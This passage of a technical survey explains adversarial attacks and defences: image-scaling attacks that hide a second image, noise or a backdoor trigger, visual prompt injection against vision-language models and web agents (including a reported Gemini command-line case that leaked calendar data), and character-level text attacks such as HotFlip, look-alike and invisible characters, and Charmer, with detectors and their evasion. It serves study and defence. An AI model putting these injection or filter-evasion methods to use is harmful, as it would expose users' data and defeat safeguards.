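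The attack stays hidden only if the pixels with high weight are sparse, which depends on the reduction ratio and the kernel width. An attacker who can choose the size of the large image controls the reduction ratio. The library sets the kernel width. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found these widths:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
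| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Bilinear scaling was the default in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, but the two implemented it differently. PyTorch used Pillow, whose kernel widens as the reduction ratio increases and overlaps neighbouring kernels.

To test the analysis, Quiring and colleagues attacked 600 ImageNet photographs with reduction ratios between 2 and 10. They measured whether VGG19 recognised the target in the shrunken copy and whether 36 people noticed it in the large image. VGG19 recognised the target in nearly every case with all three libraries, except for Pillow's bilinear method, where the success rate was 87%. Whether people noticed the target depended on the kernel. Most missed it with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5, but they always saw it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

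The size of an image can also change how a resizing method behaves. At odd whole-number ratios such as 3 or 5, the centre of each window falls exactly on a pixel. OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods then give all the weight to that pixel, so each output pixel copies a single input pixel, as in nearest-neighbour resizing.

### A flaw in front of the classifier

In an image-resizing attack, the error arises because the classifier receives a different picture from the one a person sees. The classifier may still label its input correctly, for example by answering "wolf" when it receives a clear picture of a wolf. An ordinary adversarial example instead exploits the classifier's own mistakes.

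The attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the model's architecture, weights or training data. The same altered image works on any model that uses the same resizing step, as long as the model can recognise the target. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the shrunken copy is a normal image of the wrong class. A certificate for an ℓ2 ball around the correct small image doesn't help either, because the wolf image lies far outside that ball.

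The attack can also corrupt training data. A person who checks the photographs at full size may see only correctly labelled sheep, while the training program receives wolves labelled "sheep". Similarly, an attacker can hide a backdoor trigger (a small mark that makes the trained model give an answer the attacker chose) so that it appears only after resizing.

The simplicity of resizing also helps the defender. A neural network is too complex for anyone to list all its weaknesses, but a defender can find exactly which pixels a resizing program uses and how much weight it gives each one.

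### Area resizing under attack

Quiring and colleagues recommend area resizing where equal weighting doesn't harm later steps. They tested this defense against attackers who knew about it. One attack spread small changes evenly over each block of pixels, and another changed as few pixels as possible by setting them to black or white. Both produced the target class every time, but they largely overwrote the source image and left the target visible in every case.

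They measured similarity by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are closer. They counted values above 25 decibels as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack. The first attack averaged 8.6 decibels and the second 6.7. This agrees with the formula above, by which area resizing allows at best about 8 decibels if source and target typically differ by 100 brightness levels. The second attack typically changed about half of all pixels, and never fewer than 28%.

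Choosing a source that already resembled the target raised the averages to 16 and 12 decibels, but the target was still visible. Quiring and colleagues also tried to make the attack on Pillow less visible by letting only two pixels change freely and limiting changes to the others to 10 levels. The success rate then fell to 0% for bilinear and 0.83% for bicubic resizing.

Area resizing still includes the altered pixels in its average, however, and the resulting noise can lead to a wrong label, even if it is not the one the attacker wanted.

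### Restoring the pixels that count

Another defence repairs the image before a vulnerable method shrinks it. It replaces each pixel that the method will read with the median of the pixels around it, in a window about twice as wide and high as the reduction ratio. The median leaves out any other pixels that the method will read, since an attacker may have altered those too. A faster version uses a randomly chosen pixel from the window instead of the median.

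Both filters stopped every standard attack in the tests by Quiring and colleagues. The median filter also restored the correct prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images and preserved it for about 99% of unaltered ones. The random filter was less accurate, at 88% to 98% for both groups of images. Both filters ran almost ten times as fast as VGG19.

An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change enough pixels in each window to move the median. The filter withstood this until the attacker could change about 40% of each window's pixels, but changing 20% already left clear traces. In a user study, people noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases.

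These attackers all tried to replace the whole image. The median is much less stable against small changes. Take seven pixels with values 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 110 and 120, whose median is 100. An attacker has to change three pixels by a total of 48 levels to raise the median to 120, but only one pixel by 2 levels to raise it to 102. Raising the average by 2 levels would take a total change of 14 levels.

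### Hiding noise instead of a second image

In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) exploited this weakness by using the resizing step to hide adversarial noise instead of a complete second image. Their attacker sees only the final label and must find the noise by submitting many altered images. Existing attacks of this kind try random changes to learn which directions bring the image closer to a wrong label. Gao and colleagues restricted these trials to changes that survive the resizing.

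The advantage follows from the length of $w$. Suppose a change of ℓ2 length $R$ to the small image can fool the classifier. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker can produce that change by making one of the same length to the large image. With area resizing, the change to the large image must have length $\beta R$. The large image has $\beta^2$ times as many pixels, so a change of length $\beta R$ is as faint per pixel as one of length $R$ in the small image. Area resizing therefore gives the attacker no advantage, while nearest-neighbour resizing makes the noise fainter by a factor of $\beta$.

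The experiments fit this closely. Gao and colleagues attacked a network that judges whether a person's mouth is slightly open, using OpenCV's bilinear method at ratios of 3 and 5, where it acts like nearest-neighbour resizing. They divided each change by the reduction ratio to make the lengths comparable. With 10,000 queries per image, the results were:

| Attacked image | Typical length of the noise | Success with a length of at most 2 |
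|---|---|---|
| Small image, 224 × 224 | 5.26 | 10.8% |
| Large image, 672 × 672 | 1.73 | 59.6% |
| Large image, 1120 × 1120 | 1.03 | 90.4% |

The predicted lengths for the large images are 5.26/3 = 1.75 and 5.26/5 = 1.05.

Gao and colleagues also attacked a commercial image service from Tencent, using 100 photographs. They made 3,000 queries for each photograph, at a cost of $1.18. An attack on the small image succeeded 21.8% of the time, and one that exploited the resizing succeeded 51.7% of the time.

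The median filter removed much, but not all, of this advantage. With 20,000 queries and a maximum length of 1, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on the small image, 90% on an unprotected large image and 67% on a large image behind the median filter. Gao and colleagues reached 67% by replacing the median with a smoother function when estimating directions. Without that change, the success rate was 34%.

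The random filter withstood the joint attack, even when the attacker had full access to the system. It gives every pixel in a window the same weight when averaged over its random choices, as area resizing does. Gao and colleagues conclude that a sound defence must make the whole resizing step weigh pixels uniformly. They advise building uniform weighting into the system instead of adding a filter in front of a vulnerable resizing method.

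### Detecting altered images

A detector can reveal that someone attempted an attack, which prevention alone does not, and it can also scan a collection of training images. Xiao and colleagues suggested comparing an image's brightness histograms before and after shrinking. In their sheep-and-wolf example, the similarity was 0.96 for the original image and 0.50 for the altered one.

*Decamouflage* (2020), by Kim and colleagues, proposes three other tests. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The second uses erosion, a filter that replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby, to make hidden pixels stand out. The third counts peaks in the image's frequency spectrum.

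*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares these methods with several new ones. Its frequency detectors rely on the altered pixels lying on a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable positions in the spectrum. If software shrinks an image to 224 pixels across, the peaks lie at multiples of 224 from the centre. One detector measures how strong the spectrum is at these positions, and another measures the distance from each position to the strongest nearby peak.

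The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, so guessing would score 50%. Most detectors were set to raise false alarms about 1% of the time.

| Detector | Whole image replaced | Small backdoor mark added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from expected peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Median filter, then comparison | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging (*Decamouflage*) | 98.5% | 49.7% |
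| Darkest-value filter (*Decamouflage*) | 85.2% | 49.8% |
| Counting peaks (*Decamouflage*) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The *Decamouflage* peak counter failed because it does not account for where the peaks should be. Natural images, such as a photograph of a radiator grille, can also have peaks. With a threshold fitted to the data, the method reached 77% on whole-image attacks.

The frequency detectors were the most accurate against standard attacks but were easy to evade. When an attacker added decoy peaks, the peak-distance detector's accuracy fell to 62% for whole images, and 99% of the attacks still produced the target class. For backdoor marks, its accuracy fell to 33%. However, the decoys reduced the images' brightness and contrast.

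Quiring and colleagues expect detectors that compare pixels directly to be harder to evade. Enlarging an image uses every pixel of the small copy, so whatever appeared after shrinking remains in the enlarged image. They checked the libraries' code but did not test an attack on this type of detector. They recommend combining both approaches. A majority vote of four detectors caught every whole-image attack without a false alarm.

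That recommendation covers attacks that replace visible content. When Gao and colleagues tested their faint noise against the *Decamouflage* methods, the methods could not distinguish the altered images from normal ones. The 2023 comparison by Quiring and colleagues excludes such joint attacks because they depend on the model, so its detection rates do not cover them.

### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

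Vision-language models can read text in images, which gives attackers a new use for resizing. They can try to make an instruction appear in the shrunken copy instead of changing a label. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as a command from its user.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on products including Google's Gemini (through its command-line tool, web interface and API), Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on a phone, and the AI service Genspark. Newer models often accept images of various sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

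In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker. Besides the resizing flaw, the attack relied on the default settings of the tool's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications. Those settings approved every action without asking the user.

Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing method and tailor the images to it. They recommend limiting the size of uploads and not shrinking images at all, rather than relying on a supposedly safer resizing method. Where shrinking is unavoidable, they recommend showing users a preview of exactly what the model receives. Vertex AI Studio instead showed users the full-size image. Above all, Trail of Bits advises that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

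These demonstrations prove that the attack can work on real products, but they don't show how often. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image according to the model's answers. It reports that in 100 trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one search method succeeded 87% of the time and another 91%, but its abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%.

This is weak evidence about hidden instructions because the experiment used only 20 images and one model, and it counted any unintended classification or response as a success. Zeeshan and Satti report no control that gave the model the same images without shrinking them, so ordinary adversarial noise might explain some of the successes. They call the changes imperceptible, but the changes averaged 18 to 22 brightness levels out of 255, more than the roughly 14 levels that correspond to the 25-decibel standard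 for a strong match. As a defence, they propose comparing the model's answers at several image sizes, but they did not test this.

### How far the effect extends

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, ran a larger and stricter test. They generated 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels and fixed them before querying four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. An attack counted as successful only if the model failed to report the hidden instruction at full size and did report it after shrinking. Another model judged the answers. The average success rate fell steeply as the shrunken image became larger:

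| Shrunken size | Reduction ratio | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Models rarely acted on the instruction even when they read it. In a test with web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden text in 68% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4%, compared with 37% and 2.3% for baseline images. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 3.7%, compared with 13% and 1.7% for baseline images.

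Area resizing, median filtering and blurring did not help. In a separate test, the attack's success rate was 68% without a defence and 67% to 69% with any of these. The result for area resizing seems to differ from the earlier ones because this attack probably works differently. The images by Zhao and colleagues contain the text as a coarse pattern among fine texture, and careful shrinking removes the texture and keeps the pattern. They don't depend on gaps between the pixels that the software reads. Models overlook the text at full size, but a person might notice it, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it is invisible.

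Their own defence, ScaleGuard, compares each full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. In the first test, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. In the second, an attacker who knew the detector had one round to adapt, and ScaleGuard reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 70 unaltered images in the first test or the 40 in the second, though 70 images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

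The absolute success rates depend heavily on what counts as reading the instruction. When the judge required an exact match, the success rate without a defense in the first ScaleGuard test was 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7%.

Much of the disagreement between the three works comes from how they tested the attacks. Trail of Bits tailored large images to each product's resizing method and reported examples that worked. Zeeshan and Satti adjusted each image using feedback from the model and used a loose measure of success. Zhao and colleagues used fixed images without knowing the products' resizing methods and required the text to be unreadable at full size.

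The steep decline in the table also has two possible causes, because the final size and the reduction ratio changed together. Every image started at 512 pixels, so shrinking it to 336 removes little detail. An attacker who can upload an image of 2,688 pixels gets an eightfold reduction at the same final size. Attacks that exploit gaps between pixels depend on the ratio, so the larger upload would restore the advantage unless the software uses an anti-aliasing filter. The experiment does not show whether a larger upload would also help coarse patterns like those Zhao and colleagues generated.

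## How character-level attacks choose their edits

A few typing errors in the right places can often change the topic a text classifier assigns to a news story, the sentiment it assigns to a review, or whether it marks an email as spam. An attacker can substitute several characters in the same text, and the number of possible altered texts grows rapidly with each additional substitution, so the attacker needs a way to find damaging edits without trying them all.

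### Counting the texts within reach

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. An attacker who may make $k$ substitutions can reach every text within Hamming distance $k$. For a text of $n$ characters over an alphabet of $q$ symbols, the number of texts at distance exactly $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}(q-1)^k,$$

because the attacker picks $k$ positions and then one of $q-1$ new symbols for each. With 26 letters and a space, a text of 100 characters has 2,600 neighbours at distance one, about 3.35 million at distance two and about 890 trillion at distance five. At 1,000 texts per second, a computer could test every single substitution in three seconds and every pair in just under an hour. Sets of five would take about 28,000 years.

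Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions. "Stone" and "tones" differ at all five positions, but one deletion and one insertion turn the first into the second. The same 100-character text has up to 5,327 neighbours at edit distance one: 2,600 from substitutions, 2,627 from insertions and at most 100 from deletions. A bound in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) implies that at most about 32 million texts lie within edit distance two.

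Some attackers swap neighbouring letters, a common typing error. A text of 100 characters allows only 99 such swaps. Swapping two different letters counts as two edits under both Hamming and edit distance, although it looks like a single typo.

Look-alike substitutions use a different kind of set, in which each character has its own list of permitted replacements, such as "ĉ" for "c", and the attacker may replace any number of characters. If a text has 100 characters, each with one look-alike, the set contains $2^{100}$ texts, or about $10^{30}$, and a person would read them all the same way. The set is also asymmetric if "c" has a list of replacements but "ĉ" has none.

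### Gradients for letters

Attacks on images follow the gradient of the loss in small steps. Letters are discrete, so an attack cannot change a word like "bad" by an arbitrarily small amount, and the loss has no derivative with respect to a letter.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses one-hot encoding so that the loss $J$ can be differentiated even though characters are discrete. Each character becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks its symbol. The network's first layer multiplies these lists by a table of weights, and it can do the same with lists that contain fractions. $J$ therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry, even though a list such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) corresponds to no letter.

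Replacing letter $a$ at position $i$ with letter $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss changes by

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}}.$$

HotFlip picks the position and letter with the largest estimate. One forward run of the network gives the loss and one backward run gives all the derivatives, so these two runs are enough to rank all 2,600 substitutions in the example above. An exact comparison would take 2,600 forward runs.

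Take the text "bad", an alphabet of only a, b, d and e, and these invented derivatives:

| Position | a | b | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now b) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 (now a) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 (now d) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Changing the "a" to "e" has an estimated effect of 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, the highest of the nine possible substitutions. Changing the final "d" to "b" comes second, with 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. HotFlip would therefore choose "bed" over "bab".

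That choice can be wrong because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and a substitution is a jump of length √2. Suppose the loss for "bad" is 0.2, and moving a fraction $s$ of the way from "a" to "e" gives a loss of $0.2 + s - 0.9s^2$. The slope at the start is 1.0, as in the table, but the loss peaks about halfway, at a point that doesn't correspond to any letter, and falls to 0.3 at "bed". If the loss on the way to "bab" is $0.2 + 0.5s + 0.4s^2$, it ends at 1.1. The second-ranked edit then raises the loss nine times as much as the first. An attacker can guard against this by running the network on the few substitutions with the highest estimates.

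HotFlip also treats insertions and deletions as a series of substitutions. For example, inserting an "e" into "bad" to make "bead" shifts the later letters to the right, which changes the character at several positions. HotFlip adds up the estimates for these substitutions and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of substitutions, to avoid favoring longer series.

To make several edits, a greedy search applies the best one, recomputes the derivatives for the new text and repeats. This can miss two edits that do damage only in combination. A beam search is less likely to miss them because it keeps the best $b$ partly edited texts at each step. With $b = 10$ and three edits, it needs roughly 30 forward and 30 backward runs, while measuring every substitution exactly would take up to 78,000 forward runs.

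Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that processes news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. Their beam search could change up to 10% of the characters in a story. The network misclassified more than 90% of the altered stories, even when a success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong label. When a success required only 50% confidence, the search changed 4.2% of the characters on average. About 80% of its edits were substitutions.

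HotFlip needs white-box access to choose its edits. *White-to-Black* (2019) trains a second model on those edits. The second model attacks without gradients, so an attacker who lacks white-box access can use it.

### Scoring words first

Attackers who can only submit texts and see the classifier's scores have to use their queries carefully. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that first estimates how much each word matters and then misspells the most important ones.

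The simplest of its four scores replaces a word with a marker for "unknown" and measures how far the classifier's score $F$ for the current label drops:

$$F(w_1,\dots,w_i,\dots,w_n) - F(w_1,\dots,\text{unknown},\dots,w_n).$$

The head score instead compares the first $i$ words with the first $i-1$, and the tail score compares the text from word $i$ onwards with the text from word $i+1$ onwards. The fourth score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores. DeepWordBug then swaps two neighbouring letters in each chosen word, or substitutes, deletes or inserts a random letter.

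Random typos are enough against a classifier with a fixed dictionary. Seven letters can form about eight billion strings, while a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words, so nearly every typo produces a string that the classifier treats as unknown. All four kinds of edit therefore work about equally well, except that a swap counts as two units of edit distance.

Gao and colleagues allowed an edit distance of 30. On Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, the accuracy of a word-based network fell from 95.5% to 36.2% with the combined score, but only to 93.9% when the attack chose words at random. A character-based network, which has no dictionary, fell from 95.2% to 46.4% under the simplest score. The choice of words clearly matters, but a limit of 30 edits is high enough to misspell over a third of the words in an average Amazon review and about three quarters of those in an average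 story from AG's News, a news collection that Ebrahimi and colleagues also used.

DeepWordBug also beat a white-box method in these tests, but that method used gradients only to choose which words to misspell, not to estimate the effect of each new letter as HotFlip does.

TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, makes fewer and more careful edits. It first classifies each sentence of a document separately, discards those whose label differs from the document's, and starts with the sentence that has the highest confidence. Within that sentence, it scores each word by deleting it. It then tries five changes to the highest-scoring word and keeps the most damaging:

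- inserting a space, in short words only
- deleting a letter other than the first or last
- swapping two inner letters
- substituting a look-alike or a neighbouring key, such as "0" for "o" or "n" for "m"
- replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning

TextBugger edits one word at a time until the label changes or the text differs too much from the original. On long film reviews, it succeeded between 66% and 100% of the time against ten commercial services and ready-made models, while DeepWordBug succeeded between 10% and 80% of the time. Against Amazon's service, TextBugger succeeded every time and changed 1.2% of the words, while DeepWordBug succeeded 68% of the time and changed 10%. Some of TextBugger's advantage may come from replacing whole words, which is not a character-level edit.

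### Look-alike and invisible characters

People who want to get insults past a filter often write "!d10t" for "idiot". Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, automated this without any search. Their program, VIPER, replaces each character with probability $p$ by one of up to 20 look-alikes. They compiled the look-alikes in three ways:

- The image list compares 24 by 24 pixel pictures of the characters, so "h" can become "b".
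- The description list uses the official Unicode names and picks variants of the same letter.
- The easy list gives each letter a single accented version.

Six people tried to restore the original sentences. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, they recovered at least 93% of all characters on average, and they handled the easy list almost as well as unaltered text. Three programs that label words by part of speech did much worse, scoring below 60% of their normal accuracy with 40% of the characters replaced from the description list. Their results were virtually the same with the easy list, although people found that list much easier. The programs apparently had trouble with any unfamiliar character, however closely it resembled the original.

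A classifier of toxic comments was more robust, losing 30% of its score only when $p$ reached 0.9. That is still a large loss, since random guessing scores 50% on the measure used. When VIPER replaced just 10% of the characters, about a quarter of the toxic comments received a lower toxicity score. In 55% of these cases, VIPER had by chance altered one of 20 offensive words listed by Eger and colleagues. An attacker who targets such words would need far fewer replacements.

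Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, went further and looked for edits that nobody can see. They used four kinds:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
- Homoglyphs are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".
- Reorderings use control characters, meant for mixing English with Hebrew or Arabic, to display text in a different order from the stored one.
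- Deletions add a letter followed by a backspace character, so that neither appears.

Replacing an "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" changed Google Translate's Russian output from "PayPal" to the word for "father". In another example, a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, so the French translation names account 4321. This resembles an image-resizing attack because the translator correctly translates the text it receives, but that text differs from what the reader sees.

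Boucher and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to place the edits. TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, implements this search with differential evolution, which maintains a pool of candidate edits, combines them into new ones and keeps those that do more damage. The attack needs only the model's outputs. One invisible edit significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most of them useless. In one example, a comment's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

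Edit distance is a poor measure of how visible these changes are. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, so it looks identical to the plain title despite an edit distance of 1,000. Boucher and colleagues instead require standard software to display the altered text the same way as the original, or so similarly that an average reader would not notice the difference.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that look-alikes and invisible characters survived transmission by SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS phones. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and 57% when every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike was replaced with it. When only 10% of the characters were replaced with Cyrillic look-alikes, the model lost 5.7%.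 These tests applied edits at fixed rates, so an attacker who searches for the best positions could probably do more damage with fewer edits.

### Charmer

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once, at the start. Charmer, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ranks individual character positions and repeats the ranking after every edit.

Charmer first puts a blank symbol before, between and after the characters, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". This gives a text of $n$ characters $2n+1$ positions. Replacing a blank with a character is an insertion, replacing a character with a blank is a deletion, and replacing one character with another is a substitution. Removing the remaining blanks gives the edited text. Every text at edit distance one is a single replacement away, so one procedure covers all three kinds of edit.

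Each round has two stages. In the first, Charmer puts a space at each position, or removes the space if there is one, and measures the loss. The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. Charmer keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss. In the second stage, it tries every symbol of the alphabet and the blank at each of these positions and keeps the edit with the highest loss. It stops if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise it begins another round, up to 10 edits, or 20 for the longer AG's News stories.

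For 100 characters over 27 symbols, a round takes 201 + 20 × 28 = 761 runs of the classifier, compared with 5,628 for trying every symbol at every position. A variant called Charmer-Fast keeps only the best position and needs 229. Testing positions with a space may miss effective edits, because a particular letter could do a lot of harm at a position where a space does little. This seems to happen rarely, since keeping more than 20 positions raised the success rate only slightly in tests with a single edit.

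The table shows results for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, trained to sort AG's News stories and to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset). It also includes TextFooler, which replaces whole words with synonyms, for comparison.

| Attack | News: success | News: average edits | Reviews: success | Reviews: average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 |
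| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 68.5% | 6.0 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% | 17.2 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 100% | 1.7 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 |

Charmer took 8.7 seconds per news story, compared with 0.8 for DeepWordBug. On three other tasks, which ask how two sentences relate, Charmer succeeded at least 97% of the time with an average of one or two edits. Charmer-Fast also worked on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a much larger language model that received the classification task as an instruction. It succeeded on 95.5% of the film reviews, and on 93.5% and 97.1% of the texts in two of the sentence-pair tasks.

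The comparison somewhat favors Charmer, because the attacks followed different rules. TextBugger, for example, does not delete or swap the first and last letters of a word, and it stops if the text changes too much. Charmer limits only the number of edits.

Charmer also remains a greedy search. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, criticise such searches because each choice, once fixed, rules out some later combinations. Their attack draws positions at random, favouring those that have changed the label before, and can revisit earlier choices. But it replaces whole words with synonyms, so it doesn't show how much better a character-level attack could do.

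Much recent work still uses the older attacks. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes DeepWordBug among its tests of language models that score scientific papers. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) used DeepWordBug on multiple-choice questions with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It generally reduced accuracy less than an attack that replaces words, and they concluded that modern language models cope much better with typos. That conclusion holds for random typos in important words, but it may not hold for typos chosen by Charmer's search, which beat DeepWordBug by a wide margin on Llama 2 as well.

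### Are character attacks easy to stop?

Many researchers lost interest in character-level attacks because spelling correction seemed to defeat them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used film reviews to test two such defences: a typo corrector (Pruthi et al., 2019) and robust encoding (Jones et al., 2020), which groups similar spellings and passes only the group to the classifier.

The original tests of both defences had assumed an attacker who follows five rules: never change a word's first letter, never change its last letter, leave words of fewer than four characters alone, change each word at most once, and use only lower-case English letters. Charmer's success rate depended heavily on these rules:

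| Rules the attacker breaks | Typo corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Only lower-case letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Spare the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Spare the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Spare short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| One change per word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Robust encoding stops nearly every attack that obeys the rules, but it fails when the attacker may use a capital letter or a punctuation mark. Real attackers have no reason to follow such rules, so the test is a convincing response to the claim for these two defences. Without any defence, Charmer succeeded 96.7% of the time under all five rules, so the rules alone hardly hinder it. Both defences also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 92.4% to 88.5% and 83.9% respectively.

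Adversarial training was more promising. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on reviews that Charmer had altered with one edit each. The success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64% to 20%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training did not reduce vulnerability to TextFooler, and training on replaced words slightly increased vulnerability to character edits.

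Charmer is slow to use in training because it tests every position of every text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes a faster successor, LEAF, which tries a fixed number of edits per sentence regardless of length. It is meant to train the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### Whether the text keeps its meaning

An altered text is an adversarial example only if its correct label stays the same, and a small edit distance doesn't ensure this. For example, one substitution turns "now available" into "not available", and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. The risk of changing the correct label is greatest in tasks that involve judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where Charmer usually needed a single edit.

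Attackers use several kinds of constraint to keep the intended word recognizable. HotFlip allows a change only if the new word is missing from the vocabulary, which rules out "not" but allows "noq". This works because readers can usually guess the word behind a misspelling. TextBugger protects the first and last letters for a similar purpose.

A more general method measures the similarity of whole sentences. A separate neural network turns the original and the altered text into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the attacker requires that the cosine of the angle between them,

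$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2},$$

stays above a threshold, which is 0.8 in TextBugger. Charmer has no threshold, but its altered film reviews averaged 0.90 and DeepWordBug's 0.80.

Similarity scores are weak evidence that an edit preserves meaning, because the network that computes them can make the same kinds of mistake as the classifier under attack. It may give a low score to a text with invisible characters added, although readers see no difference, and a high score to two texts that differ only in "now" and "not". Other common measures suit word replacement better than typos. Guo and colleagues, for instance, also count grammatical errors and measure how predictable the text is to a language model, and a harmless misspelling can score badly on both.

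Tests with people measure more directly whether altered text is still understandable. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 600 news stories by topic, half of them altered so that a classifier mislabelled them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered stories. Li and colleagues report that readers correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's texts. Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that one leading word-level attack changed the meaning of 56.5% of its texts.

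The news test is fairly easy, however, because a story about football remains recognisable with several words garbled. In a short review, the attacked word may be the only one that expresses an opinion, and a reader who can't make it out can't infer the label.

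## Character errors, tokenizers and language models

Most language models receive text as pieces called tokens rather than as individual letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. The model looks up a vector of learned values for each number and computes its answer from those vectors. Editing one character can therefore change much more of the model's input than that character.

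### How one letter breaks a word

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the list of tokens, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the list is full. Common words usually end up as single tokens. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

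The table shows each step of applying an invented list of six merges to the word "problem". In the right-hand column, the word is misspelled "prpblem" because the typist hit "p" instead of the neighbouring "o".

| Merge | Correct word | Misspelt word |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | p r o b l e m | p r p b l e m |
| p + r | pr o b l e m | pr p b l e m |
| l + e | pr o b le m | pr p b le m |
| o + b | pr ob le m | pr p b le m |
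| le + m | pr ob lem | pr p b lem |
| pr + ob | prob lem | pr p b lem |
| prob + lem | problem | pr p b lem |

In this example, the tokenizer keeps "problem" as one token but splits "prpblem" into four ("pr", "p", "b" and "lem"). The two words share no tokens, although only one letter in seven has changed, and every later token in the text moves three places along. Real token lists hold tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and the exact split differs between models. A person reading "prpblem" still sees six correct letters in their places, but the model receives a vector for each of the four tokens and can connect them with "problem" only if it has learned to, for example from misspellings in its training data.

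### Misspelt text in machine translation

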